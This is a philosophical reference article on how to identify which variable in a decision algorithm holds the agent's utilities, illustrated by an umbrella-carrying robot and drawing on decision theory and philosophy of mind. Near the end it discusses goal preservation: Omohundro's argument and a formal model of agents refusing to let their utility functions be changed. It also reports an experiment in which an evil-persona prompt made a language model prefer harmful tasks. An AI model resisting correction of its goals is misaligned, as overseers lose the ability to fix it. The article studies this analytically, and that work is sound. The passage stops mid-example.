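# Structural criteria for finding the utility variable in a decision algorithm

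## The problem of unlabelled variables

A decision algorithm is a procedure that uses internal variables to turn evidence into choices. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, explains these choices with two quantities: how likely the agent thinks each state of the world is, and how good each outcome is by the agent's own standard. If a variable in the algorithm holds the second quantity, it is the utility variable. It is easy to find when a programmer has labelled it "utility", but brains and machines that learned their behaviour in training have no such labels. A structural criterion is a test that identifies the utility variable by its role in the algorithm, without relying on information about what the agent values. This reference covers five such tests.

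The problem has a long history in philosophy. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined knowing every physical fact about a man, Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes and desires. It became a design problem when people proposed giving an AI human values by reading them from a model of the brain. Human values are complicated, so a list written by hand could leave out something important. June Ku, in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, therefore starts from a complete causal model of human brains and has the AI work out the values from that. Such a model would give white-box access, which means full knowledge of the algorithm's steps and variables, whereas black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. But the variables would be unlabelled, so someone would still have to identify which of them are the values.

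### Credence, utility and the umbrella robot

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to a state of the world. It can differ from the objective chance. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a coin lands heads 30% of the time but Mary thinks it is fair, so her credence in heads is 0.5. Utility measures how strongly an agent wants an outcome. This can differ from how happy the outcome would make the agent, who may want it because it is fair or honourable.

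The expected utility of an action is a weighted average. Each possible outcome o of action A contributes its utility, weighted by its probability given the action:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The running example is a robot that uses this rule to decide whether to carry an umbrella. It has five registers, or memory slots.

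| Register | Contents | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r1 | 0.3 | probability of rain |
| r2 | 8, 6, 0, 10 | payoffs: umbrella in rain, umbrella when dry, no umbrella in rain, no umbrella when dry |
| r3 | 6.6, 7 | scores for taking the umbrella and for leaving it |
| r4 | no umbrella | the choice |
| r5 | 0.7, 0.2 | chance of a rain forecast if it will rain, and if it will not |

Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather, so the robot can use r1 for both actions:

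Umbrella: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.6

No umbrella: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7

It leaves the umbrella at home. Now suppose a forecast of rain arrives. Belief updating normally follows Bayes's rule, which gives the new credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The robot needs the overall probability of a rain forecast. The probability of rain and a forecast of rain is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The probability of a dry day and a mistaken forecast of rain is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The total is 0.35, so r1 becomes 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6. The new scores are 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2 with the umbrella and 0.4 × 10 = 4 without it, so the robot takes the umbrella.

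Doubling every number in r2, or adding 5 to each, changes no choice, because both scores change in the same way. The relative gaps between the numbers do matter, so a ranking of the outcomes would not be enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, rain has probability 0.6, carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry and unencumbered has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the three utilities become 4, 2 and 8, their order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

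### Representing choices and producing them

This robot has a part that represents utility, but as Arbital's *Utility function* points out, an agent can behave consistently with a utility function without representing one. With the payoffs in r2, taking the umbrella is 8 better than leaving it when it rains and 4 worse when it is dry, so the robot takes it whenever the probability of rain is above one third. A second robot could drop the payoff table and compare r1 with a stored value of 1/3. A third could hold no probabilities, only the instruction to take the umbrella when the forecast is rain. Given the same forecasts, all three robots behave alike.

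Economists and philosophers often use a representation theorem to derive utilities from behaviour. According to a typical theorem, if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions (for instance, that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then those preferences maximise expected utility for some probability function and some utility function. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object to reading this as a description of the agent. They note that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one. In their other example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, although they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

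Choices also don't determine a single pair of functions. The undated draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a method for changing credences and utilities together, state by state, so that every choice stays the same. Applied to the robot, the method might change r1 from 0.3 to 0.5, multiply the two rain payoffs by 0.3/0.5, and multiply the two dry ones by 0.7/0.5, so that r2 holds 4.8, 8.4, 0 and 14. The scores are still 6.6 and 7. After a rain forecast, r1 rises to about 0.78, the scores become 5.6 and 3.1, and the robot takes the umbrella, as it did with the original values. This rescaled pair describes a robot that thinks rain is more likely but cares less about it, and no record of umbrella choices could distinguish it from the original robot.

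Whether it matters which pair is the true one depends on what utilities are. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) distinguish behaviourists, who treat utilities as a way of re-describing patterns of choice, from mentalists, who take them to be real features of the agent. They side with the mentalists, who regard utilities much as physicists regard electrons, as real though nobody sees them directly. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the behavioural reading of preference even for those who want everyday psychological explanations of choice. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalist reading for describing agents but finds the behavioural one indispensable for saying how they should choose. The search for a utility variable makes sense only on something like the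 mentalist view, because for a strict behaviourist the original table and the rescaled one are equally good.

Some recent experiments on language models show the two kinds of utility side by side. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) observes that a model's preferences are easier to examine than a person's because its route from options to choice is open to inspection. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had the model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a utility score to each task. These scores only represent the model's choices. The researchers then found a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted the scores, with a correlation of about 0.87 on tasks it had not been fitted to. When a prompt to play an evil character changed the model's preferences, the readings along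 this direction changed too, and harmful tasks scored above benign ones. Pushing the activity along the direction for one task and the opposite way for its rival moved the chance of the model choosing the first task from about 1% to 99% across the range they tested.

That is good evidence of an internal variable that partly functions as a utility. But the search began with utilities fitted to choices, so the researchers knew what they were looking for. The link between such scores and other behaviour also needs testing case by case. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites work in which models gave donation advice in line with their preferences, but those preferences had mixed or no effect on how well the models performed tasks.

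### Only numbers and arrows

If we delete the last column of the robot's table and the words in r4, an observer sees five registers and the flow between them. r5 and an outside signal feed into r1, r1 and r2 feed into r3, and r3 feeds into r4. How could this observer tell that r2 is the utility?

The obvious clues to which variables hold probabilities and which hold utilities are weak. The numbers in r1 and r5 lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, but dividing the payoffs by ten would put the values in r2 in the same range (0.8, 0.6, 0 and 1) without changing any choice. A machine also doesn't have to store its credences on that scale. It could store 9p + 1 or 10 to the power p in place of each probability p, and correct for the difference later in the arithmetic; *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through both cases. The multiplication in r3 doesn't show which factor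 is the probability, since 0.3 × 8 and 8 × 0.3 are the same number. An observer with white-box access can see that r1 holds 0.3 and not 0.5, but this rules out the rescaled pair only if the observer already knows that r1 is the credence.

The five criteria propose better clues:

- The utility does not change when beliefs are updated.
- It survives reflection: the agent would still hold it after thinking it over.
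- When the agent moves to a new situation, its utility carries over, though its plans may not.
- Of all the ways to divide the algorithm into utilities and the rest, the right one gives the shortest description.
- The utility causes the choice, so an intervention on it (setting the variable by hand and leaving the rest of the system alone) changes what the agent does.

A structural criterion may select the wrong variable or more than one. A cruder test, which takes the utility to be whatever the robot picks the largest of, returns r3, but r3 holds the scores of actions and changes with every forecast. A search for tables with separate entries for rain and dry weather returns both r2 and r5. For the robot that stores only the value 1/3, it is unclear what a good test should return. That number is a ratio of payoffs, 4 / (8 + 4), so it contains some information about the utility, but no variable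 records how good any outcome is.

The other question is why the variable a criterion selects should count as representing values. With the umbrella robot, we know the answer is r2 and may be inclined to accept any test that returns it. With a brain, we have no known answer to check against. Anyone who accepts a criterion because its results look like values is relying on a prior view of what values are, so the identification depends less on the algorithm's structure than it seems to.

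### Three grounds for a criterion

A defender of a criterion could answer the second question by appealing to prediction, to the concept of desire, or to what deserves promoting. These are different kinds of reason, and a criterion supported by one may not be supported by the others.

Prediction is the most modest aim. Someone who knows r2 can work out what the robot will do after any forecast, or in a drier climate. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a reward function, the counterpart of a utility function in machine learning, is usually a much shorter and more robust description of a task than a list of what to do in each situation. But the rescaled pair predicts just as well. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer, whose "mindless economics" is the main target of Dietrich and List, would accept that result,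 because they regard two theories with the same implications for choice as the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about more than its evidence, just as archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. This allows for a fact about which table the robot really uses, but we would need something other than predictive success to identify it.

Predictive accuracy also does not distinguish what people want from impulses that overcome them. Meacham and Weisberg mention the familiar case of people who give in to temptation despite knowing that it is against their interest. A variable for the strength of the temptation may forecast their behaviour very well. One participant in the online dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* complains of a related error, in which people infer values from an agent's choices and then use those same values to explain the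 choices.

The second ground is conceptual: the selected variable is the utility because it fits what we mean by "desire". Lewis held that common sense contains a theory of persons, made up of platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to perception and to action. Whatever system in a person more or less fits these platitudes is that person's system of beliefs and desires. Lewis saw decision theory as a tidied-up part of this common-sense theory. He kept specialist scientific findings out of the common-sense theory because defining desire by them would change the subject. On this approach, r2 qualifies because, together with r1, it makes sense of what the robot does with the umbrella. This explains why the label fits, which prediction alone does not. But Lewis's platitudes are not neutral about values. Interpreters often rely on charity, the rule of preferring interpretations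 on which the agent is coherent and rational. Lewis's own Principle of Charity goes further and has the interpreter ascribe to the agent the desires the agent ought to have. Lewis held that the interpreter's own opinion settles which desires those are, since the alternative is to "go by an opinion we don't hold".

The remaining ground for a criterion is a view about what deserves to be promoted. Plans to build an AI around a person's values need this ground, because the AI will act on whatever variable the criterion selects. Someone can agree that a variable predicts a person's choices, and that "desire" is the right word for it, and still doubt that anyone should help satisfy it. The philosopher Wedgwood separates the two in theory, taking utility to measure an agent's preferences but defining rational choice by a kind of expected goodness. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour cannot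 reveal a person's reward function without a normative assumption, a premise about what someone values, or what counts as their error, that observation cannot supply. They present this as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Their proof concerns behaviour, and white-box access provides much more than that, but the contents of r2 and the arrow from r2 to r3 are still facts about what is the case, so by Hume's point no "ought" follows from them alone.

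## 1957 to 2016: values as what evidence leaves unchanged

When the rain forecast arrived, the umbrella robot raised its credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.6 but did not change its payoff table. To apply the oldest of the five criteria, we give a system evidence, see which variables change, and look for the utility among those that don't. Economists often assume from the start that evidence changes beliefs but not utilities. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni 2008) lists five ideas that go into such a theory, including that new information affects a person's choices through beliefs and not through tastes. Philosophers reached the same view by asking what a desire is.

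### Direction of fit

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but if the man's list doesn't match what he bought, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's list because it ought to fit the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because the world ought to fit it.

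An observer who has only registers and arrows to look at can see that a variable changed, but not that it ought to have changed. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, offered a version without the "ought". He was defending Hume's view that belief alone never moves anyone to act. He argued that having a motivating reason means having a goal, that having a goal means being in a state the world must fit, and that only desires are states of that kind. To give "fit" a literal meaning, he described what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not p. A desire that p tends to persist through such a perception, and it disposes the person to bring p about. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge stops believing it on opening the door and seeing none. Someone who wants there to be milk goes on wanting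 it, and may go to the shop.

Smith's test compares contents, since the perception has to contradict what the person believes or desires. An observer cannot read such contents from unlabelled registers, so a structural criterion has to use a coarser test, based on whether a variable changes at all when evidence comes in.

### Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object to the role of perception in Smith's account. If a driver perceives that the road is wet, she already believes it is, so a definition of belief that relied on perceiving would be circular. Smith avoided this by referring only to a perception with a certain content, which could be an illusion. But an illusion may have no effect on a belief. On hot days drivers often see what look like puddles ahead, and an experienced driver does not tend to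 stop believing that the road is dry. The appearance would remove her belief only if she also believed that it was accurate, or at least that it was evidence.

Sobel and Copp also give cases in which the tendencies are reversed. Fred is sure that it won't rain, and stays sure as he watches black clouds approach and admits that it looks like rain. Jim would keep believing that 2 + 2 = 4 whatever he seemed to see. Sue supports whichever team has been doing well lately. She wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win, but this desire disappears when she sees them losing, as a belief would. One might answer that her real and lasting desire is to be on the winning side. Sobel and Copp reply that she can satisfy it only by forming a genuine desire for a particular team to win.

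Lloyd Humberstone had tried to remove the circularity in 1992 by denying that Smith meant to define belief at all. Sobel and Copp think Smith did mean to define it. This dispute hardly matters for the umbrella robot, because an observer can see where the outside signal enters without deciding whether to call it a belief. The stubborn beliefs matter more. Smith's "tends to" allows for exceptions, which may cover Fred, but Jim's belief in arithmetic has no tendency to yield.

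Other philosophers have gone back to the "ought". Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that Humberstone's own analysis has a problem similar to Smith's, and defines the two directions by normative relations. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition of a desire that P as a state that gives you "a subjective reason to make P the case" if P is false. This seems to deal with Fred's case, because his belief that it won't rain gives him no reason to stop the rain, no matter how he reacts to the clouds.

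Sobel and Copp had already rejected Nick Zangwill's earlier normative account. They hold that the norms of evidence can't be what makes a state a belief, because a state is subject to those norms because it is a belief, much as a killing is wrong because of the facts that make it murder. *A State of Besire* (2021) describes the meaning of direction of fit as still in dispute between causal and normative readings. Even if the normative reading is right, it doesn't provide a structural criterion, because to apply it to the robot, an observer would have to know which registers give the robot reasons to act, and that is close to knowing which registers hold its values.

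### Desirability and fully specified worlds

Decision theory can explain why some desires vanish when evidence arrives without giving up the idea that values stay fixed. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey assigned utilities, which he called desirabilities, to propositions. He treated a proposition as a set of possible worlds, each of them a complete way that things could be. The desirability of a proposition A is a weighted average over the different ways in which A could be true:

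V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A & Sᵢ)

The Sᵢ are mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case. For the robot, let A be "I take the umbrella" and let the possibilities be rain and dry weather. V(A) is the umbrella's score in r3, which is 6.6 before the forecast and 7.2 afterwards. A is a broad proposition because it leaves the weather open. The forecast moves weight from the dry worlds to the rainy ones, so the average changes even though the robot still cares about the same things.

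"I take the umbrella and it rains" settles everything that matters to the robot. Its desirability is a single payoff, 8, rather than a weighted average, so new evidence doesn't change it. r3 holds the desirabilities of two broad propositions, and r2 holds those of four fully specified worlds. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same division. In it, an agent's credences change with sensory information, and its utilities depend on those credences and on an "intrinsic utility function" over the things it ultimately cares about.

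This helps the criterion better handle desires that change with new information. A woman who wants a job until she hears about the hours has learned something about which worlds the job would bring, but her ranking of those worlds may not have changed. The test should therefore look for the values of complete worlds and ignore ordinary desires, most of which are for broad propositions.

### Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

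The criterion would have nothing to find if desires were themselves beliefs of a certain kind. David Lewis formulated this possibility as the Desire-as-Belief thesis, and argued against it in papers of 1988 and 1996. According to the thesis, a rational agent desires A exactly as much as she believes that A is good. If Å stands for the proposition that A is good, then

V(A) = P(Å)

Utilities would then be credences, and evidence would change them like any others. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, set out the simplest of Lewis's arguments against it. Lewis needed one more premise, Invariance, which is that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. With a subscript for what the agent has learned, this is

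V_A(A) = V(A)

If the thesis holds both before and after the agent learns A, the two equations give P(Å) = P(Å | A), so her credence that A is good must be independent of whether A is true. But updating by Bayes's rule can destroy this independence. Suppose she gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of A true or false with Å true or false. Then P(Å) and P(Å | A) are both 1/2. Now she learns that at least one of A and Å is true. Three combinations remain, with probability 1/3 each, so P(Å) rises to 2/3 while P(Å | A) is still 1/2. To keep satisfying the thesis, she would have to break Bayes's rule. Lewis concluded that rationality can't require desires to match beliefs about the good.

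Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Invariance conflicts with the theory that Lewis was using. They apply Jeffrey's formula to a tautology T, such as "B or not B":

V(T) = V(B) × P(B) + V(not B) × P(not B)

A tautology is always certain, so Jeffrey gave it a constant desirability, normally zero. When the agent becomes certain of B, P(B) is 1 and the last term disappears, which makes B exactly as desirable as the tautology (V_B(B) = V(T)). If Invariance were also true, B would have had that desirability all along, as would every other proposition she could learn, and she would be indifferent to everything. The proof still works if B is true at only one possible world, so limiting Invariance to complete worlds doesn't remove the conflict. The conflict went unnoticed, or at least uncorrected, for some time. Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, observes that both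 Jeffrey and James Joyce accepted a thesis that implies Invariance in their books on decision theory.

This effect comes from the scale, so it is less of a problem than it looks for a criterion that relies on the values of complete worlds staying fixed. Jeffrey's desirabilities measure how welcome a piece of news would be. If you are almost certain to survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly news, whereas hearing that you won't would be terrible. Suppose the robot has already left its umbrella at home. Its payoffs are 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, so with a 0.3 probability of rain it expects 7. Relative to that expectation, rain is worth −7 and dry weather +3. After the forecast it expects 4, so rain is worth −4 and dry weather +6. Both numbers have changed, but dry weather is still 10 better than rain. Bradley and Stefánsson make the general point that the order of the worlds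 can stay the same while the numbers that represent it change.

A machine that stored news values would change its whole utility table at every forecast, so an observer looking for a register that never changes would miss the table. The observer has to compare the differences between entries instead, and ignore any shift that affects them all equally.

Rejecting Invariance doesn't save the simple form of Desire-as-Belief. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, say 90% certain, and you find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one. The thesis would then require a credence of about 1.8 that it would be good to save both, and no credence can exceed 1. The thesis fails here because it has room for only two levels of goodness. John Broome's alternative from 1991, Desire-as-Expectation,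 allows many:

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A)

Here Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this follows from Jeffrey's formula once the worlds are sorted by how good they are. Broome thought followers of Hume and their opponents could both accept it, since they disagree only about what makes a world good. The mathematics of updating therefore doesn't settle whether values can respond to evidence.

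### The robot and its rivals

When the robot receives the forecast, r1, r3 and r4 change, while r2 and r5 stay the same. The test therefore correctly rejects the scores in r3. But it can't distinguish the payoffs in r2 from the table of forecast reliability in r5, because a forecast changes neither, just as appearances don't change Jim's arithmetic.

An observer could exclude r5, which feeds into r1, by requiring that the utility play no part in updating. This requirement adds a condition about the arrows, and it doesn't remove every unwanted constant. The robot that stores only the value 1/3 has an unchanging register that records no outcome's worth. Another robot might keep its starting credence of 0.3 in one register and a log of forecasts in another, and work out the current probability when needed. The starting credence would never change, though it is a belief. The test does better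 with a robot that tracks how often forecasts turn out right, because that robot would revise r5 and leave r2 as the only fixed table. But something in its updating procedure would still have to stay fixed for it to learn at all.

Skipping r5 would still leave the rescaled pair. Karni's general recipe multiplies the credence in each state of the world by a positive number γ chosen for that state, divides the payoffs in that state by the same γ, and then rescales the credences to sum to 1. With γ = 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather, the weights 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.6 and 0.7, so the credence in rain is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 0.46. The rain payoffs fall from 8 and 0 to 4 and 0. The scores become 5.08 with the umbrella and 5.38 without it, which are the old 6.6 and 7 divided by 1.3, so the robot still leaves the umbrella at home.

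A forecast of rain is 3.5 times as likely when rain is coming as when it is not (0.7 against 0.2), so receiving one multiplies the odds of rain by 3.5. In the rescaled pair, this raises the odds from 6:7 to 3:1, a credence of 0.75, compared with 0.6 in the original pair. The new scores are 4.5 and 2.5, and the robot takes the umbrella. The payoffs of 4, 6, 0 and 10 have not changed, so they pass the test just as the original payoffs do.

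This pair is still possible even though r2 holds 8 and not 4. On the rival reading, r1 leaves out a factor of 2 that belongs to the robot's credence in rain, and the payoffs in r2 include it instead. Evidence never changes this factor, so observing what evidence changes can't show whether the factor belongs to the credence or the payoffs.

A larger family of alternatives has the same advantage. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked with a theory in which the weight of each world can depend on how desirable that world is. For constants a, b, c and d,

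P′(w) = P(w) × (cV(w) + d)

V′(w) = (aV(w) + b) / (cV(w) + d)

where cV(w) + d is positive for every world, ad − bc is positive, and the new weights are again adjusted to add up to 1. The desirability of any broad proposition changes by the same formula as that of a single world. Since the formula gives higher results for higher inputs, the ranking of actions survives. The last column of the table uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 1.

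| | Original pair | Rescaled pair | Jeffrey-Bolker pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoffs, before and after the forecast | 8, 6, 0, 10 | 4, 6, 0, 10 | 4.44, 3.75, 0, 5 |
| Credence in rain before | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.33 with umbrella, 0.18 without |
| Credence in rain after | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.63 with umbrella, 0.43 without |
| Scores before (umbrella, none) | 6.6, 7 | 5.08, 5.38 | 3.98, 4.12 |
| Scores after (umbrella, none) | 7.2, 4 | 4.5, 2.5 | 4.19, 2.86 |

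The criterion doesn't rule out the Jeffrey-Bolker pair either, because its credences follow Bayes's rule, its payoffs stay fixed, and its choices match those of the original robot. But unlike in the rescaled pair, taking the umbrella now counts as evidence of rain, because the transformation gives extra weight to better worlds, and a rainy world is better with an umbrella than without one. The robot uses a single number in r1 for both actions. An observer who insists that credences about the weather mustn't depend on the umbrella can therefore reject the Jeffrey-Bolker pair, but will still have to accept the rescaled one.

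The rescaled pair matches the original only while the robot's actions don't affect the chance of rain. Karni warns about this in connection with moral hazard, the problem that insured people may take less care. An insurer who attributes the wrong credences and utilities to a customer can describe the customer's present choices correctly but mispredict their choices after new information. Suppose the robot already has its umbrella and must choose between a route with a 0.3 chance of rain and one with a 0.6 chance. By the original payoffs, the wetter route is better, 7.2 against 6.6. If the rescaled payoffs apply on both routes, with credences of 0.46 and 0.75, the drier route is better, 5.08 against 4.5. The criterion of transfer to new situations depends on cases like this, but they don't help the updating test, since neither payoff table changes when evidence arrives.

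### Can evidence change what an agent values?

The test also assumes that evidence doesn't change an agent's ends. Suppose the robot carries the umbrella for an owner and has credence 0.4 that the owner minds getting wet. The payoff for going without an umbrella in the rain is 0 if the owner minds and 10 if not, so the expected payoff is 6. With rain at 0.6, leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6, which beats the 7.2 for taking it, so the two go out without it. It rains, and the owner grumbles. If grumbling has probability 0.6 when the owner minds and 0.2 when not, the robot's credence that the owner minds rises to 2/3. This evidence lowers the expected payoff that the robot acts on from 6 to 3.3. The next time rain is at 0.6, leaving the umbrella scores only 6.0, and the robot takes it.

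A defender of the criterion can answer that the real utility is the rule "0 if the owner minds, 10 if not", which hasn't changed. The grumbling changed only a credence about the owner. Lewis defended Invariance in much the same way. He held that a fully specified world includes the truth about what is good in it, so learning about goodness can change how likely the world is but not how desirable it is. For example, he wrote that he would have to value highly a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly for ever, but would give it almost no credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this defence needs worlds that include claims about their own goodness, and that people can believe in facts about goodness without accepting such worlds. They point to a framework by Bradley and Christian List that pairs each factual world with an evaluative one and leaves such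 claims out.

Treating every change of values as a change in credences may keep the criterion true, but it can also leave very little for the criterion to identify as values. In the limit, the only fixed item is the rule that if A is good to degree i, then A is desirable to degree i. Bradley and Stefánsson call a version of this the Principal Moral Principle. A monk and a hedonist could both accept this rule and differ only in their credences about what is good, which the criterion would classify as beliefs.

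There is a fair case that people do learn what is valuable. Graham Oddie suggested that an ideal agent would keep her desires in harmony with her ethical beliefs, so she would change her desires when those beliefs changed. The case doesn't require objective goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson note that "good" can simply mean "satisfies my considered desires", and people often find out that something they wanted doesn't satisfy them. A follower of Hume will describe this as learning about the means to a fixed end, satisfaction, but that description would fit whatever the person learned, so the fact that it fits is weak evidence of a fixed end.

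Even with a dog, it is hard to tell whether experience has changed its values or only its beliefs. Commenters disagreed about this under Wei Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that a dog poked with a hot poker as soon as it barks will come to value barking less. Another replied that the dog's ultimate values haven't changed, because it still wants to avoid pain and has learned that barking brings pain. The same commenter thought that evolution would favour fixed values, because an animal that revised its interest in food or sex would leave fewer descendants. The answer was that the dog's brain may just weaken the connections that lead to barking. In that case, the change is in connection strengths that don't divide into beliefs and values, and a test based on what experience changes will class them as beliefs by default. Stuart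 Armstrong later used a weaker premise, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

### Why preferences would divide at all

Wei Dai's post raised the more basic question of why human preferences should split into beliefs and values. The split matters in practice because people tend to think that beliefs can be mistaken and that values can't, or not to the same degree. Some proposals for AI would correct humanity's mistaken beliefs but treat its values with much more respect.

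Part of the puzzle is why preferences fit the expected-utility formula even roughly. The formula requires Independence, the condition that what you prefer to happen in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. For example, if you would rather get an apple than an orange when a coin lands heads, you still prefer the apple whichever fruit you would get on tails. Wei Dai thought that human preferences approximately satisfy this condition but couldn't say why. He was not persuaded by the argument that people who violate it will trade in circles and lose money, because preferences can violate Independence without being circular. Some commenters doubted that human preferences satisfy it at all.

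The other part is why an agent would use one probability function and one utility function, when other combinations represent the same preferences. Vladimir Nesov had shown that two probability functions are enough. The robot's r2 could store each payoff already multiplied by the probability of its weather, which gives 2.4, 4.2, 0 and 7. The first two numbers add up to the score for taking the umbrella, and the last two add up to the score for leaving it. (Nesov's version also rescales the products so that they behave as probabilities.) After the forecast the numbers are 4.8, 2.4, 0 and 4, and the robot can get them by applying the forecast directly to the old products, just as it would update a credence. This robot makes the same choices as the original, but it has no payoff table that stays the same when evidence arrives. The forecast table r5 would be the only register to pass the test.

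In the discussion, Wei Dai tentatively answered that keeping the utility separate saves computation, because the agent then does only half of the Bayesian updating. He also suggested that evolution may have favoured people who started from similar probabilities and differed mainly in their utilities. Someone who shares my starting point and trusts me can accept my conclusion without seeing the raw evidence. Both explanations make a fixed table of values a convenience for creatures with limited computing power who talk to one another. He left open the possibility that the division is an accident of human evolution and not a common feature of rational minds, though he didn't claim that this was likely. An observer would therefore have to find out whether an unfamiliar algorithm keeps its values in a separate table before using this test to look for one.

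## 1971 to 2021: values as what survives reflection

People give up some desires as soon as they think about them and keep others no matter how long they think. This suggests a second criterion, that the utility is whatever the agent would still hold after reflection. The updating test gives the algorithm evidence about the world, while the reflection test has it reason about its own variables.

"Values as what survives reflection" can refer to two different ideas. The first is endorsement, which says a person's values are the desires they approve of having, so a craving they wish to be rid of isn't one of their values. The second is goal preservation, which says an agent's utility function is what it would refuse to change if it could rewrite its own program. The umbrella robot has no attitudes towards its own payoff table, so it endorses nothing, but it might still refuse to let anyone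 replace the table.

### Endorsed desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are for things like a drug or a walk, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. He was mainly interested in cases where a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. He compared two addicts, each of whom may crave a drug and also want to stay off it. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to win, and when he takes the drug he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The other addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no preference about which desire wins. The introductory summary *Frankfurt's Theory* adds a willing addict, who wants to crave the drug and would do whatever it took to get the craving back if he lost it.

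All three take the drug, so an observer judging by behaviour would attribute the same values to them. By the endorsement test, the unwilling addict values abstaining, the willing addict values taking the drug, and the wanton values neither.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt relied on information instead of second-order desires, asking which desires would survive if the person vividly and repeatedly considered the relevant facts. This is a full-information account, on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew what each option would be like. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) supports such accounts with two cases in which a person's actual desires don't match what would benefit them. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Someone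 else has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

David Lewis combined second-order desires with better acquaintance in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999). He defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He said that to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and that conditions are ideal when we imagine it fully and accurately. The unwilling addict doesn't value the drug, because he doesn't want to want it. Lewis called the theory subjective because it reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, but people can still be wrong about their values if they haven't imagined the options well.

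Even if this account of values is right, what it identifies may not be a utility. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) points out a tension between Lewis's view that a rational agent maximises expected value and his view that it is wrong, in everyday ethics, to judge actions only by how good their outcomes are. Nolan guesses that Lewis would have condemned someone who stole from friends and family until they were destitute in order to give more to an effective charity, even if the charity did more good than the theft did harm. A person could reflect on this and endorse a rule against stealing, which isn't a measure of how good any outcome is. An observer could turn that rule into a utility by counting the theft as part of the outcome and giving it a low value, but the person's reflection would still have produced a rule.

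### Goals that an agent would refuse to change

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument and looked for the conditions under which it fails.

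In their model, each action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also chooses the utility function or the policy that it will use at the next step. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.) The value of an action a after a history h has the general form

Q(h, a) = E[u(next step) + γ × V(what follows)]

where E is the expected value and γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later steps. Everitt and colleagues compared three agents that fill in this formula differently. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will go on making the choices. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it takes into account that the new policy will make the choices.

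Suppose someone offers the umbrella robot a new payoff table, with 10 for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it, whatever the weather. For simplicity, the robot makes one umbrella decision after the offer and has no forecast.

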